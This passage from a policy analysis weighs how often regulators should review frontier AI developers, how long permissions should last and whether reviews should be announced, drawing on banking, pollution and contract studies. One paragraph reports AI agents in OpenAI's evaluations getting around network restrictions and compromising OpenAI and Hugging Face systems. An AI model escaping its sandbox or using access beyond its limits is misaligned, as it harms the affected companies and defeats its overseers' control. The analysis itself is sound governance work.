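|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and safety culture | Slowly | Low | Every 6 or 12 months |
| Security, access controls and logs | Moderately | Medium | Every 6 or 12 months, with monitoring between reviews |
| Training and release decisions | With each decision | Varies with the decision | At each major training run, release or serious incident |
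| Model behaviour and safeguards | Quickly, sometimes within days | High | Automatic monitoring, with deep tests before release and after major changes |

High costs complicate the argument for testing models often. If testing a model costs four times as much as reviewing the company's governance, and the findings go out of date four times as fast, the formula gives the same interval for both. Cheaper checks are worth running more often. With 16 changes a year and the same rate of harm as before, an automatic test costing $2,000 a run would be worth repeating about every three days. But an automatic test can detect only the problems its designers thought of, so occasional deep reviews are still necessary.

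Scheduled reviews can be less frequent when certain events trigger reviews themselves. Suppose that 12 of the 16 yearly changes are releases, incidents or other events that the auditor hears about at once, and that each triggers a narrow review. The scheduled review then has only four hidden changes to find, and its best interval lengthens from three months back to six. This works only if the developer reports the events promptly and the narrow reviews find the problems.

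Brundage and colleagues suggest that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it. A material change in any of these would downgrade the certificate until an auditor had reviewed it. Similarly, an aviation organisation must apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets its requirements. But AI developers update their systems far more often, and experts have not agreed on how large a gain in capability should require a new certificate. Without an agreed threshold, auditors and developers could argue about every update.

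A developer's governance can also change between yearly reviews. When Anthropic replaced its safety policy in February 2026, for instance, any audit of compliance with the old policy lost much of its value. A new safety policy is easy to notice, so it makes a good trigger for another review.

### How long a competent check takes

If a competent review takes two months and a regulator demands a report every month, the auditor will have to run several reviews at once or leave things out. To measure this limit, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two figures for each new generation of a system: the time to build, from the start of training until the system is ready for release, and the time to check, which is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review.

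An independent body would define what the review covers before it starts. The review would cover what the system can now do, what people can no longer trust it to do, and what the team still cannot explain. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this a check because a team can finish a list of tasks but may never finish understanding a system. The team can still complete the list on time and be wrong about the system.

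Rosenbacke and colleagues worry about what they call review debt, which builds up when a developer starts on a new generation before anyone has properly assessed the problems found in the last one. They do not claim that checking must be faster than building. Each developer would therefore also publish a rule, fixed in advance, stating what reviewers must complete before it takes the next major step. A developer could publish the figures and the rule without waiting for its competitors, but Rosenbacke and colleagues think a binding version needs a contract, since a developer that bound itself alone could fall behind.

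Developers would have a reason to manipulate both figures. A developer could, for example, start timing the build late or define the review so narrowly that it was bound to finish on time. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have an outside supervisor do the timing, keep the raw logs and record the building time in stages. They warn against reading the ratio of the two times as a measure of safety, because the length of a review does not show how good it is.

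One recent example supports the proposal. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. So even insiders took about two months to recognise what they had seen. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that developers should record such delays, but they do not draw a general rule from this single case.

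Suppose a review takes two months. If a system undergoes four material changes a year, arriving at random, there is about a 51 per cent chance that nothing material changes during the review. With 16 changes a year, the chance is only 7 per cent, so the report will almost always describe a system that has since changed.

If a review takes $k$ years to complete, every change does harm for an extra $k$ years, which adds $\lambda h k$ to the yearly cost however often reviews take place. With 16 changes a year and a two-month review, this comes to about $10.7 million, more than the $8 million a year that quarterly reviews cost. Cutting one month from the review would save $5.3 million a year. In such a case, the regulator should first help the auditor work faster, perhaps through permanent access to the developer's systems or automatic tests prepared before the review begins. It could also protect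 the public by requiring the developer to delay a release until the auditor has finished.

### Whether more frequent reviews change conduct

So far, reviews have reduced harm only by finding problems that already exist. They might also prevent problems, if a developer takes more care when it expects a check soon. No one can yet test this well on frontier AI developers, but there is evidence from factories and banks.

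Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with an environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test whether more inspections reduced industrial pollution. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants, so the regulator could not direct the extra inspections to the plants it suspected most. The plants that received extra inspections complied only slightly better with the emission standards.

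The extra inspections also found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose. Duflo and colleagues combined the experiment with a model of how the regulator selects plants. They found that it inspected half the plants less than once a year, but could inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In their simulations, inspections the regulator directed reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

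This held even though the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted. The threefold figure comes from the simulations, so it depends on the model as well as the experiment. It still suggests that requiring inspectors to visit every plant equally often can waste much of their time.

The evidence from banking is more favourable to frequent reviews. Regulators examine risky banks more often, so a simple comparison can make examinations look useless or even harmful. Rezende and Wu (2013), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoided this problem by using a legal threshold. US regulators had to examine most banks at least every 12 months but could wait up to 18 months for healthy banks below a size limit. For the banks they studied, that limit was $250 million in assets from 1994 and $500 million after the law changed in 2006.

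A healthy bank just below the size limit should be very similar to one just above it, apart from how often examiners visit. Rezende and Wu therefore compared banks on either side, using data from 1994 to 2012. Because the limit changed during that period, they could also separate its effect from anything else that happened to banks of those sizes. Banks just below the limit went about 98 days longer between examinations than banks just above it.

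They estimate that shortening the interval by 100 days had these effects:

| Measure | Average bank | Change from a 100-day shorter interval |
|---|---|---|
| Return on equity | About 12% | Up 1.68 percentage points |
| Non-performing loans, as a share of all loans | About 1% | Down 0.64 points |
| Loans written off, as a share of all loans | About 0.4% | Down 0.09 points |
| Provisions for loan losses, as a share of all loans | About 0.4% | Down 0.16 points |

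Examinations had no clear effect on how much interest the banks earned relative to their loans. Rezende and Wu infer that examiners led banks to hold safer assets, which reduced their losses. If the examiners had only made banks admit to bad loans they were hiding, the recorded share of such loans should have risen, but it fell. The estimated fall is almost two-thirds of the average, which is very large for a change of about three months in the time between visits, so its exact size deserves some caution.

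The effect also comes from a narrow group of banks. Emmons (2012) pointed out in his *Discussion of "The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance"* that an earlier version of the paper covered small American banks and could not show how supervision affects large banks or banks in other countries. The banks in the final sample were also already healthy, since only banks with good ratings and enough capital qualified for the 18-month interval.

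Removing examiners seems to do damage. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied a reduction in supervision that the institutions' own behaviour had not caused. The affected institutions made riskier loans, grew faster, relied more on low-quality capital and became more likely to fail. Their failures also cost more, partly because regulators took longer to close insolvent institutions. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, an account of this research, risky property investments rose by about 7 percentage points as a share of assets. The institutions also used accounting tricks to overstate their capital.

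### Applying the evidence to AI developers

The banking studies support having regular reviews more strongly than they support any particular interval for AI. Rezende and Wu compared intervals of roughly 12 and 18 months, so their results don't show whether monthly reviews of a frontier model would be better than quarterly ones. The outcomes they measured also show up in a bank's accounts within a few years, whereas a regulator of AI developers wants to prevent rare disasters and may never see enough of them to tell whether its reviews are working.

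Bank examiners also have advantages that most AI auditors lack. They can see confidential records, give the bank a rating that has consequences and take action against it. According to Rezende and Wu, the federal agencies devoted more than 10,000 people and over $2 billion a year to supervision and related work around 2010. Doubling the visits by an AI auditor who sees only what any customer can see would probably achieve much less.

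The lesson from Gujarat applies mostly to choosing which models, safeguards and internal uses to examine at each developer. An environmental regulator has to choose among many plants, but a regulator with only a handful of frontier developers can visit them all. An auditor that repeats the full checklist every quarter may spend most of its time on things that have not changed, much as the Gujarat inspectors spent time visiting plants that were already fairly clean. It could instead use incident reports and monitoring data to choose where to look, and keep a few random checks in case those sources are misleading.

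Bank regulation also shows how to make a longer interval conditional on good behaviour. The OCC, the federal agency that supervises national banks, adopted a rule that lets banks with less than $3 billion in assets wait 18 months between examinations if they have a good rating and enough capital, are not under a formal enforcement order, and have not changed hands in the past 12 months. An AI regulator could similarly move a developer from quarterly to half-yearly reviews after several good ones, and return it to quarterly reviews after a serious incident or a large gain in capability. The regulator should be more cautious about adopting a size limit, because a small company can also develop a dangerous model.

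## Choosing a permission period that developers can invest under

The permission period is a separate choice from the review interval. The main argument for a longer period is that developers pay for a model long before they earn the money back, and each renewal in between gives officials a chance to demand a share of the earnings.

### Hold-up on a $1 billion model

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and then earns $150 million a month above running costs for twelve months, until a newer model replaces it. A developer with a secure twelve-month permission earns $1.8 billion over that period, which leaves $800 million after training costs.

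Now suppose the regulator grants three months at a time. At the first renewal, the developer has spent $1 billion, earned $450 million and expects to earn another $1.35 billion. An official who wants a concession can hint that granting it would make renewal go more smoothly. Refusing won't bring back the $1 billion, so the developer may accept terms it would have turned down before training.

In return for renewing a permission, an official may demand something other than money, such as free use of the model by government departments, a new data centre in a particular district, or more favourable answers to questions about a politician. The regulator's staff may care only about safety, but a minister who appoints their director or sets their budget can pass a demand through them. A developer that has seen a rival's renewal stall may offer a concession before anyone asks.

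If each renewal costs the developer half of the next quarter's revenue, or $225 million, three renewals cost $675 million and leave it with $125 million. If each costs two-thirds, or $300 million, the developer pays $900 million and loses $100 million. It would still agree every time, since paying $300 million is better than losing $450 million. But a developer that expected these demands would not have trained the model, so there would be no model for the public to use and no concessions for the official to collect.

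The same calculation works for other periods. Let $I$ be the cost of the model and $R$ its total revenue, earned at a steady rate over $n$ equal permission periods. If the regulator takes a share $s$ of the revenue in every period after the first, the developer keeps

$$R - I - sR\,\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

| Permission period | Renewals in the year | Developer keeps, if each renewal costs half of the next period's revenue | Developer keeps, if each costs two-thirds |
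|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0 | $800 million | $800 million |
| 6 months | 1 | $350 million | $200 million |
| 3 months | 3 | $125 million | −$100 million |
| 1 month | 11 | −$25 million | −$300 million |

Most of the developer's loss comes from having any renewal during the model's life. At a half share, shortening the permission period from twelve months to six costs the developer $450 million, while shortening it from three months to one costs a further $150 million.

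A regulator that looked further ahead could take more. Suppose that at each renewal it demanded half of everything the developer still expected to keep. At month nine, the developer expects to keep the final quarter's $450 million, so it pays $225 million. At month six, it expects to keep $675 million, made up of the next quarter's $450 million and the $225 million left after the month-nine payment, so it pays $337.5 million. By the same reasoning, it pays about $394 million at month three. The three payments total $956 million, and the developer loses $156 million on the model.

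Hold-up discourages investment only to the extent that developers expect it. A developer that saw a one in four chance of facing the two-thirds demands would expect to pay $225 million on average, and would still train the model. The threat is weaker when many people rely on the model, because officials would have to answer to them for refusing permission. It is stronger when users could easily switch to a rival, because an official can then punish one developer with little harm to the public.

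A permission can protect the investment even if it is shorter than the model's life. At $150 million a month, the developer recovers its $1 billion in six and two-thirds months. With a secure permission of seven months, it would make a small profit even if the regulator took everything it earned afterwards.

### Telling a concession from a safety condition

A safety condition can cost a developer as much as a concession, but the public may gain more from it than the developer loses. Suppose a review in month five finds that the model can guide an amateur through an attack on a hospital network, and at the next renewal the regulator requires a safeguard costing $225 million. If the safeguard prevents $400 million of expected harm, the public gains $175 million more than the developer loses.

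A developer should allow for such costs when it decides whether to train a model. If making the model safe would cost more than the $800 million, the model was not worth training. A permission that shielded the developer from that cost would encourage it to impose risks on other people.

An official with a genuine safety finding might use it to extract a concession, by demanding a $225 million safeguard when a $50 million one would do and then offering to accept the cheaper one in return for something else. Rules could guard against this by requiring the regulator to state in writing what it has learned since its last decision, how the new condition addresses it, and why a cheaper one would not. They could also require the regulator to impose the same condition on every developer whose model has the same fault, because singling out one of them would be grounds for suspicion.

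### Franchises and coal contracts

Economists studied this problem in other industries long before it arose in AI. One proposal was to auction the right to run a monopoly, such as a water supply, for a limited time and then auction it again. *Revenue Based Auctions and Unbundling Infrastructure Franchises* traces the idea from Chadwick in 1859 to the economist Harold Demsetz.

*Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* (Williamson, 1976) examines how franchise bidding would work for cable television. Short franchises let a city adapt as it learns, but they depend on newcomers competing on equal terms at each renewal. Newcomers are at a disadvantage because the existing operator's staff already know the system, and because a newcomer would have to negotiate with that operator over the price of cables and equipment that outlast the franchise. Long franchises encourage investment in such equipment,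 but nobody can foresee every change when writing the contract. The operator and the city therefore renegotiate, and the city may give way rather than admit that it chose badly.

In AI, too, either side could hold up the other. Once hospitals and banks have built their software around a model, its developer could ask for looser conditions halfway through a five-year permission, knowing that officials would be reluctant to shut the model down. A longer permission shifts some bargaining power from the regulator to the developer.

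Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, studied 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities and found strong support for the theory that firms with more to lose from repeated bargaining commit for longer. For example, a power station built beside a mine would be worth much less if the mine stopped supplying it, so its owner has good reason to want a long contract.

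In *Determinants of Contract Duration*, Kozhevnikova and Lange repeated the test on 1,914 American coal contracts, which lasted 4.4 years on average. Contracts for power stations beside a mine ran about 8 to 18 years longer than others, depending on the region, but they made up only about 1 per cent of the sample, and the estimates for two of the three regions are statistically weak. The evidence that contracts are shorter when buyers have alternatives is firmer. New contracts were roughly three to six years shorter after railway deregulation in 1980 made it easier to buy coal from distant mines.

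Firms often choose their investments and contracts together, so a simple comparison may confuse cause and effect. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, dealt with this by using a 1990 environmental law that changed how closely power stations were tied to particular coal, and also found wide support for the theory.

Coal contracts show what investors want, and they suggest that a developer's need for a long permission depends on whether it could use its investment elsewhere. They are a poor guide to what the public needs from a permission, because both parties to a coal contract choose its length, and neither faces a risk like that of an AI model turning out to have a dangerous new ability.

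### Why effort may rise towards expiry

*Building Reputation for Contract Renewal* (Iossa and Rey, 2013) argues that short contracts can be better when investments have lasting effects, and that long contracts can give people more reason to prove themselves. This is nearly the opposite of the usual view, which is that lasting investments need long contracts and that short contracts make people try harder because they must soon prove themselves again. The paper begins with an Italian university canteen whose caterer improved the food about two months before its contract ended, won a renewal and went back to its old standard within weeks.

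In the model, a firm provides a service whose quality the buyer can observe but could not prove in court, so the contract cannot reward quality directly. The firm's only reward for improving is a better deal at renewal. Quality carries over from one period to the next with probability $p$, which is at least one half, so the buyer learns more from recent performance than from older performance. Let $\Delta$ be the extra value of good performance in one period, and $\delta$ the value today of a dollar next period.

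A badly performing firm that improves just before renewal raises the chance that it will perform well in the next period from $1-p$ to $p$. If buyers compete for its services, it gains

$$\delta(2p-1)\Delta.$$

Suppose $\Delta$ is $100 million, $p$ is 0.9, $\delta$ is 0.95 and the improvement costs $50 million. Improving in the last period before renewal brings the firm $76 million, which is more than the cost, so the firm improves then. Improving one period earlier would only reduce the chance that the firm needs the same improvement later, which saves $0.95 \times 0.8 \times 50$, or $38 million. That is less than the $50 million cost, so the firm waits until the last period.

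A longer contract means fewer renewals to prepare for, but gives the firm more to gain from winning each one. If improvements last, the firm has enough reason to make them even under short contracts, and the buyer gains from more frequent renewals. If improvements fade quickly or cost a lot, the firm needs the prospect of a longer contract to make them worthwhile. Iossa and Rey's equations favour single-period contracts with the numbers above, and three-period contracts if $p$ falls to 0.7.

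The result contradicts the usual view because the firm in this model earns nothing extra from its improvement until the contract ends. Joskow's coal companies earned back their investments during their contracts, so they wanted long ones. Iossa and Rey note that their result would change if the investment lowered the firm's costs during the contract. In an earlier version of the paper, they studied such investments and found that the incentive to make them falls as renewal approaches.

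An AI developer invests in both models and safeguards. It trains a model to earn revenue during the permission, and hold-up is a reason to make that permission long. Better safeguards may earn it little until the regulator decides whether to renew, so shorter permissions could give it more reason to build safeguards that last. This argument depends on the regulator noticing good safeguards and rewarding them. If the regulator takes half of the developer's revenue whatever the developer does, frequent renewals don't encourage better safeguards.

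A developer might also do something cheaper that only looks good at renewal. Iossa and Rey warn in the abstract of the 2010 version of *Building Reputation for Contract Renewal* that window-dressing crowds out productive investment late in a contract. In the 2013 version, the firm can choose between a lasting improvement and a cheaper temporary effort. It always prefers the temporary effort just before the buyer's decision. Earlier on, with $p$ at 0.9 and $\delta$ at 0.95, it prefers the lasting improvement if that costs less than 1.76 times as much as the temporary effort. A developer close to expiry might likewise patch the prompts it expects the regulator to try without fixing the underlying weakness.

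There is some evidence that conduct changes as contracts near their end. Iossa and Rey cite a study of 25 British passenger rail franchises between 1997 and 2000, in which voluntary investment in trains rose towards the end of the contracts. Professional basketball players also improved in the year before signing a multi-year contract and then got worse. Neither case involved rare disasters, and a developer that is careful only in the last three months of a three-year permission could do great harm before then.

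### Ofgem's return to five years

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, sets price controls that limit what gas and electricity network companies can collect from customers. When it introduced its current framework in 2013, it made the controls last eight years, partly to encourage long-term thinking. In 2018 it decided to go back to five years.

Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Framework* (2018) gives the reasons. Some cost allowances had turned out too high and some performance targets too low, and companies' returns were higher than Ofgem had expected. A limited review midway through the eight years let Ofgem correct little. CEPA's *Review of the RIIO framework and RIIO-1 performance* (2018) reports that most network companies were on course to spend less than their allowances. Ofgem also doubted that it could forecast the networks' needs even five to ten years ahead, or list in advance every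 way its forecasts might go wrong.

It considered keeping the eight-year period and widening the mid-period review, but rejected this because a wide review would in effect create two short periods. Companies would then have little more reason to think long term than under a five-year control. An AI regulator would weaken a three-year permission in the same way if it could rewrite every condition at a yearly review.

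Most respondents supported the change. Western Power Distribution was the only network company to oppose it. Groups that wanted power lines buried also objected, because such projects usually take longer than five years. Ofgem answered that companies had often started a project under one price control and finished it under another. Several companies warned against a period shorter than five years, which they thought would make investment less certain.

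Network companies can accept five-year price controls because they do not have to recover the cost of a pipeline in five years. Ofgem lets them recover an asset's cost over its economic life, which can span several price controls. It resets the terms often but largely preserves investors' claim to recover past spending. An AI developer has no similar claim, so if its permission ends after three months, it has no right to recover the rest of its training costs from customers.

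Ofgem has kept to its decision in its *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025), which sets another five-year period, from April 2026 to March 2031. The companies submitted their plans in December 2024, sixteen months before the period began. If an AI regulator took that long to renew a permission, many models would be out of use before it finished.

### Models held back from Europe

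Developers sometimes keep models out of a market because of regulation. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI found that companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of them in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK, compared with the United States. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU.

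Of the 68 delays and non-releases, GovAI tentatively attributes 56 mainly to regulation, and most of those to data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had caused any, though the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period. The effect on users was often small. EU users waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-ranked model, but developers there could build on it immediately. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in the EU or UK.

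John Lidiard, one of the researchers, said in a comment published by Euronews (2026) that policymakers should account for such delays when they design AI rules. The data supports this in general but is weak evidence about permission periods. None of the cases resulted from a permission coming up for renewal, and GovAI had to infer the companies' reasons from public sources. The data also covers only models that already existed, so it can't show whether regulation has stopped a company from training one.

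The size of the market explains part of this. Suppose a foreign regulator controls a fifth of the revenue in the $1 billion example, or $360 million. Even if the regulator took all of that revenue, the developer would keep $440 million, so it would still train the model and might not sell it there. A regulator in the developer's home country can do more damage, especially if it can stop the training or block exports.

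GovAI suggests that delays may have become rarer because regulators clarified how data protection law applies to language models, or because the companies became better at complying. If the clarification helped, publishing the grounds for a decision could matter as much to developers as lengthening the permission.

### Short-lived models and long-lived data centres

The $1 billion example spreads the model's revenue evenly over a year, but a new model may earn most of its money early, before rivals catch up. The faster a model loses its value, the less officials can extract by threatening not to renew its permission. If the same $1.8 billion arrived in quarterly amounts of $900 million, $500 million, $300 million and $100 million, renewals that each cost half of the next quarter's revenue would take $450 million in total. The developer would keep $350 million, compared with $125 million when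 revenue is even. If each renewal cost two-thirds of the next quarter's revenue, the developer would still keep $200 million.

When a model's earnings come early, the regulator's first decision is riskier for the developer. By the time the developer asks to release a model, it has paid for the training but has yet to earn any of the $1.8 billion. A long permission doesn't protect it from demands at that stage, which is when the US pre-release reviews of 2026 took place. To reduce the risk, the regulator would have to commit before training to the grounds on which it could refuse a release.

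Data centres are exposed to renewal decisions for longer than individual models are. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on a data centre that lasts five years and uses it to train and run a new model each year. Each model has a secure twelve-month permission and earns $800 million before the cost of the data centre, so the developer makes $2 billion over the five years after paying for it. But the developer also needs an operating licence, which it must renew every year. If each of the four renewals costs it two-thirds of the next year's $800 million, it pays about $2.13 billion and ends up losing about $133 million, even though the regulator honoured every model permission.

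The danger shrinks if the data centre has other uses. If the developer could rent it to another company for $300 million a year, the most it would pay at a renewal is $500 million, because above that it would earn more by renting the data centre out. Over four renewals it would then break even. A developer that rents its computing power from a cloud company has less to lose, unless it has signed a long lease.

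For now this is mostly a warning to lawmakers, because the annual filings required by Illinois and the FRONTIER Act give officials little to bargain with. A future licence that expired every year and depended on a judgement of the developer's safety would give them more.

### Protecting investment without protecting a dangerous model

A regulator can reduce hold-up by fixing the criteria for renewal before the developer invests. A developer that can show it meets them has less reason to pay for a favour. But Ofgem could not foresee everything even for gas and electricity networks, and frontier models can develop dangers that nobody has listed. The regulator could fix how much risk it will accept and how it will decide, but remain free to choose new tests. It could then refuse to renew permission for a model because the model enables an unfamiliar kind of cyberattack, but not because of how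 the model answers questions about a minister.

However, a developer judged only on fixed criteria has no reason to go beyond them. In Iossa and Rey's model, discretion at renewal gives the firm a reason to improve things that a contract can't specify. The regulator could keep to the published criteria when it decides whether the developer may continue, and use its discretion to reward good conduct in other ways, such as fewer routine visits.

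An expectation of renewal works in a similar way. The regulator promises to renew unless it finds a specific reason not to, so the developer can refuse an improper demand without risking its permission. But if renewal becomes nearly certain, the developer has less reason to improve its safeguards before each renewal, and the regulator may end up with the entrenched operator that worried Williamson. A developer should therefore lose the expectation after a serious breach. Some regulators go further and vary the permission period according to a firm's record.

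Limits on new conditions protect the developer between renewals. The regulator could be allowed to impose a condition on an existing model only if a new finding made it necessary, and to apply other changes only to the developer's next model. The public would wait less time for those changes in AI than in most industries, since developers replace their models so quickly. A cap on the cost of new conditions is harder to defend. A cap of 10 per cent of revenue would limit the cost of three quarterly renewals to $135 million and leave the developer $665 million, but it could block an expensive safeguard that the model badly needed. If the cap exempted safety conditions, officials would have a reason to describe every demand as a safety condition, so a court or an independent panel would have to be able to check whether it was.

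The length of the permission could also depend on how much the developer has earned. *Revenue Based Auctions* attributes many of the problems with temporary franchises to fixing their length in advance, and Engel and Fischer (2016) show that for some projects the best franchise lasts longer when demand is low. An AI permission on these terms would run until the model had earned back its $1 billion. This would keep the least successful models in use for longest, however old their safety tests were, though the same rule might suit a toll road. It would also give the developer a reason to exaggerate its costs.

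The most promising remedy is to separate the developer's licence from the permission for each model. The licence would last for several years and cover things that change slowly, such as security and management, while each model's permission would last perhaps seven to twelve months in the $1 billion example. Smith's proposal already has separate licences for the data centre, for training and for release, though these need not last equally long. *Contracting on Time* describes a precedent for using different periods in one agreement. General Motors' contract with Fisher Body, which made car bodies, gave the Fisher brothers a share of profits for five years but bound the companies to an exclusive arrangement for ten.

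In the data centre example, a three-year licence would let the developer earn $2.4 billion on its $2 billion investment, so it would not make a loss even if the regulator took all the later profits. A five-year licence would let it keep the full $2 billion of profit, but the regulator would have to wait two more years to reconsider a company it had come to distrust. The shorter licence is therefore better for the public if the developer would build the data centre anyway. These figures depend on a profit forecast, which developers would have a strong incentive to understate.

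A long licence does little to protect a developer's investment if the regulator can use model permissions to get the same concessions. If permissions are renewed quarterly and each renewal costs half of the next quarter's revenue, the developer is left with only $125 million per model, or $625 million from five models towards a $2 billion data centre. The limits on new conditions therefore have to apply to both the licence and the model permissions. The regulator also needs to be able to withdraw the licence early for a grave failure, such as deliberately hiding a dangerous capability. Otherwise, a developer that lost permission for one model could train the next in the same way.

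Ofgem considered a similar mixture of periods, with five years as the default and longer allowances for some activities. It worried that companies would move costs from one category to the other to increase their returns. An AI developer could likewise describe a new model as an update to one that already has permission. The licence would have to specify in advance how much retraining, or how large a gain in capability, makes a model new.

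## Choosing between announced and surprise reviews

A developer that expects a review may take more care beforehand. How much more depends on what it could lose and whether it knows the review date.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose a developer can save $g$ each month by cutting a corner, for example by monitoring only a fraction of the work its AI agents do inside the company. Reviews occur at random, an average of $m$ times a month, and each has a probability $p$ of finding the violation. If one does, the developer loses its stake, $R$, which includes any fine, the remaining value of the permission if the regulator revokes it, and the developer's prospects of renewal.

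In one day, or about a thirtieth of a month, the developer saves $g/30$ and runs a risk of about $mp/30$ of losing $R$. Complying therefore pays when

$$mpR \ge g.$$

With savings of $2 million a month, a 50 per cent chance of detection and a stake of $100 million, the regulator needs at least $2/(0.5 \times 100)$, or 0.04, reviews a month, which is one every 25 months on average. If the stake is $10 million, it needs one every two and a half months.

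More thorough reviews can replace more frequent ones, because doubling $p$ has the same effect as doubling $m$. False alarms weaken deterrence, since a developer that might lose its stake anyway gains less from complying. If each review wrongly accuses a compliant developer with probability $f$, the condition becomes $m(p-f)R \ge g$. With a $100 million stake, a 10 per cent false alarm rate would require the regulator to conduct a review every 20 months instead of every 25.

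The two stakes could belong to the same developer at different times. If a permission earns $10 million a month, the developer has $100 million at stake with ten months left and $10 million with one month left. If the rate of reviews stays the same, deterrence weakens as the permission runs out. The prospect of renewal can offset this. If the developer would earn another twelve months, worth $120 million, with a clean record and lose the renewal with a violation, it has $130 million at stake even in the last month.

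A long permission gives a developer more to lose only if the regulator can revoke it. Otherwise, a developer with three years left on its permission has little to fear from the regulator except a fine. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and if that were all the developer could lose, the regulator would need four reviews a month. With the $3 million maximum for repeat violations in New York and Illinois, it would still need one about every three weeks. Lawsuits and bad publicity may cost a developer more than the fine, but the regulator does not control them.

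The developer also has to believe that the regulator would carry out its threat to revoke permission. If hospitals and banks depend on a model, the regulator might do so in only one proven case out of ten. The threat of losing a permission worth $100 million would then deter the developer no more than a certain loss of $10 million. Suspending the model for one month would also cost the developer $10 million, and officials might be much more willing to do it.

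The condition applies only to violations that a developer chooses to commit. Deterrence cannot prevent a weakness that no one at the company has noticed, so regulators also need reviews that look for such weaknesses.

### Violations that a developer can undo in time

The developer's choice changes if it knows the date of each review and can undo the violation beforehand. Suppose the review comes once a year, and restoring full monitoring takes two weeks and costs $1 million. The developer can reduce monitoring for eleven and a half months, saving $23 million, then restore it and pass the review. Raising the stake from $100 million to $1 billion would not change this choice, because the reviewers would never find the violation.

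To prevent this, the regulator would have to hold reviews often enough that the developer gained nothing by cutting the corner again. With monthly reviews, the developer could cut it for only two weeks at a time, and would save only the $1 million that it then had to spend. Reviews on known dates would therefore have to be monthly to work as well as random reviews that average 25 months apart.

Announced reviews deter violations much better if a violation leaves a record that the developer cannot alter. Violating the requirement for a whole interval of $T$ months saves the developer $gT$ and costs it an expected $pR$ at the review, so it complies as long as $T$ is no more than $pR/g$. With the $100 million stake, the longest such interval is 25 months, the same as for random reviews. Tamper-proof logs can therefore give announced reviews much of the deterrent effect of surprise reviews.

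Some likely cases at an AI developer are:

| Violation or weakness | How quickly the developer could correct it | Review likely to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring switched off to save computing power | Minutes | Surprise visit, or an inspection of tamper-proof logs |
| Agents given wider permissions without the required approval | Hours, though the approval stays missing unless someone forges it | Check of a random sample of past changes |
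| Too few staff to investigate alerts | Months | Announced visit |
| Use of a training method the developer had promised to avoid | Only by retraining the model | Announced visit with access to training records |
| Weakness that nobody at the developer knows about | Not until someone finds it | Long, deep review, announced or not |

Air pollution in the United States provides good evidence of how people respond to a published schedule. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many of its monitoring sites measure particulate pollution only once every six days, on dates it announces before the year begins. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare those days with the days in between. Particulate pollution around the sites was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days. Hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle, so Zou attributes the gap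 to the schedule. There was no gap around sites monitored daily, and the gap disappeared once a site's monitor was retired.

The average effect is small, about the size of the difference in pollution between weekdays and weekends. But the gap exceeded 7 per cent when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and almost disappeared when the same county's air had recently been clean. Local governments, which face penalties if their county breaches the limit, may have helped to lower pollution on monitored days. In a sample of 346 cities and metropolitan areas, Zou found that officials were 10 per cent more likely to issue a public pollution warning on a monitored day.

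An AI developer close to a safety threshold would have a similar reason to behave better on known review dates. A published schedule may therefore mislead the regulator most about the developers for which it most needs accurate results. Daily pollution monitoring cost less than twice as much as monitoring one day in six ($41,000 versus $21,000 per site per year, according to 1993 EPA figures). Zou could detect the problem only because a satellite also took measurements on the other days. An AI regulator would need its own independent source, such as logs from days when no reviewer was present.

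### Reviews that inform and reviews that deter

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a firm whose quality is either high or low and can change at any time. Effort makes high quality more likely but costs the firm money, and customers pay according to how good they believe the firm is. An inspection shows everyone the firm's true quality. The regulator commits to an inspection schedule that keeps the firm working hard at all times.

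If the regulator mainly wants information, it should inspect on fixed dates. Just after an inspection it knows the firm's quality, so it would learn almost nothing from another one the next day. Its knowledge then goes out of date, and it should inspect again once the value of knowing more justifies the cost. A random inspection might come much too early. Varas and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which undergo basic checks every 400 to 600 flight hours. They think fixed dates suit firms that already care about quality for their own reasons.

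If the regulator mainly wants to encourage effort, it should inspect at random, with the same chance of a visit every day regardless of when the last one took place. When inspection dates are fixed, a firm has the least reason to work hard just after an inspection, because some of what it achieves will wear off before the next one. To keep the firm working then, the regulator has to schedule the next inspection sooner, which gives the firm more incentive than it needs for the rest of the interval.

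The saving from random inspections can be large. Let $r$ be the firm's yearly discount rate, $\lambda$ the average number of times a year that its quality can change, and $k$ the yearly cost of effort as a share of what a firm known to be good would earn. Define $q = k(r+\lambda)/\lambda$. The firm keeps working if fixed inspections are no more than

$$\frac{\ln(1/q)}{r+\lambda}$$

years apart, or if random ones arrive at a yearly rate of at least

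$$(r+\lambda)\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If $r$ is 0.1, $\lambda$ is 0.9 and $k$ is 0.45, $q$ is 0.5. The regulator must then inspect every 8.3 months if the dates are fixed, but only every 12 months on average if they are random, which cuts the number of inspections by almost a third.

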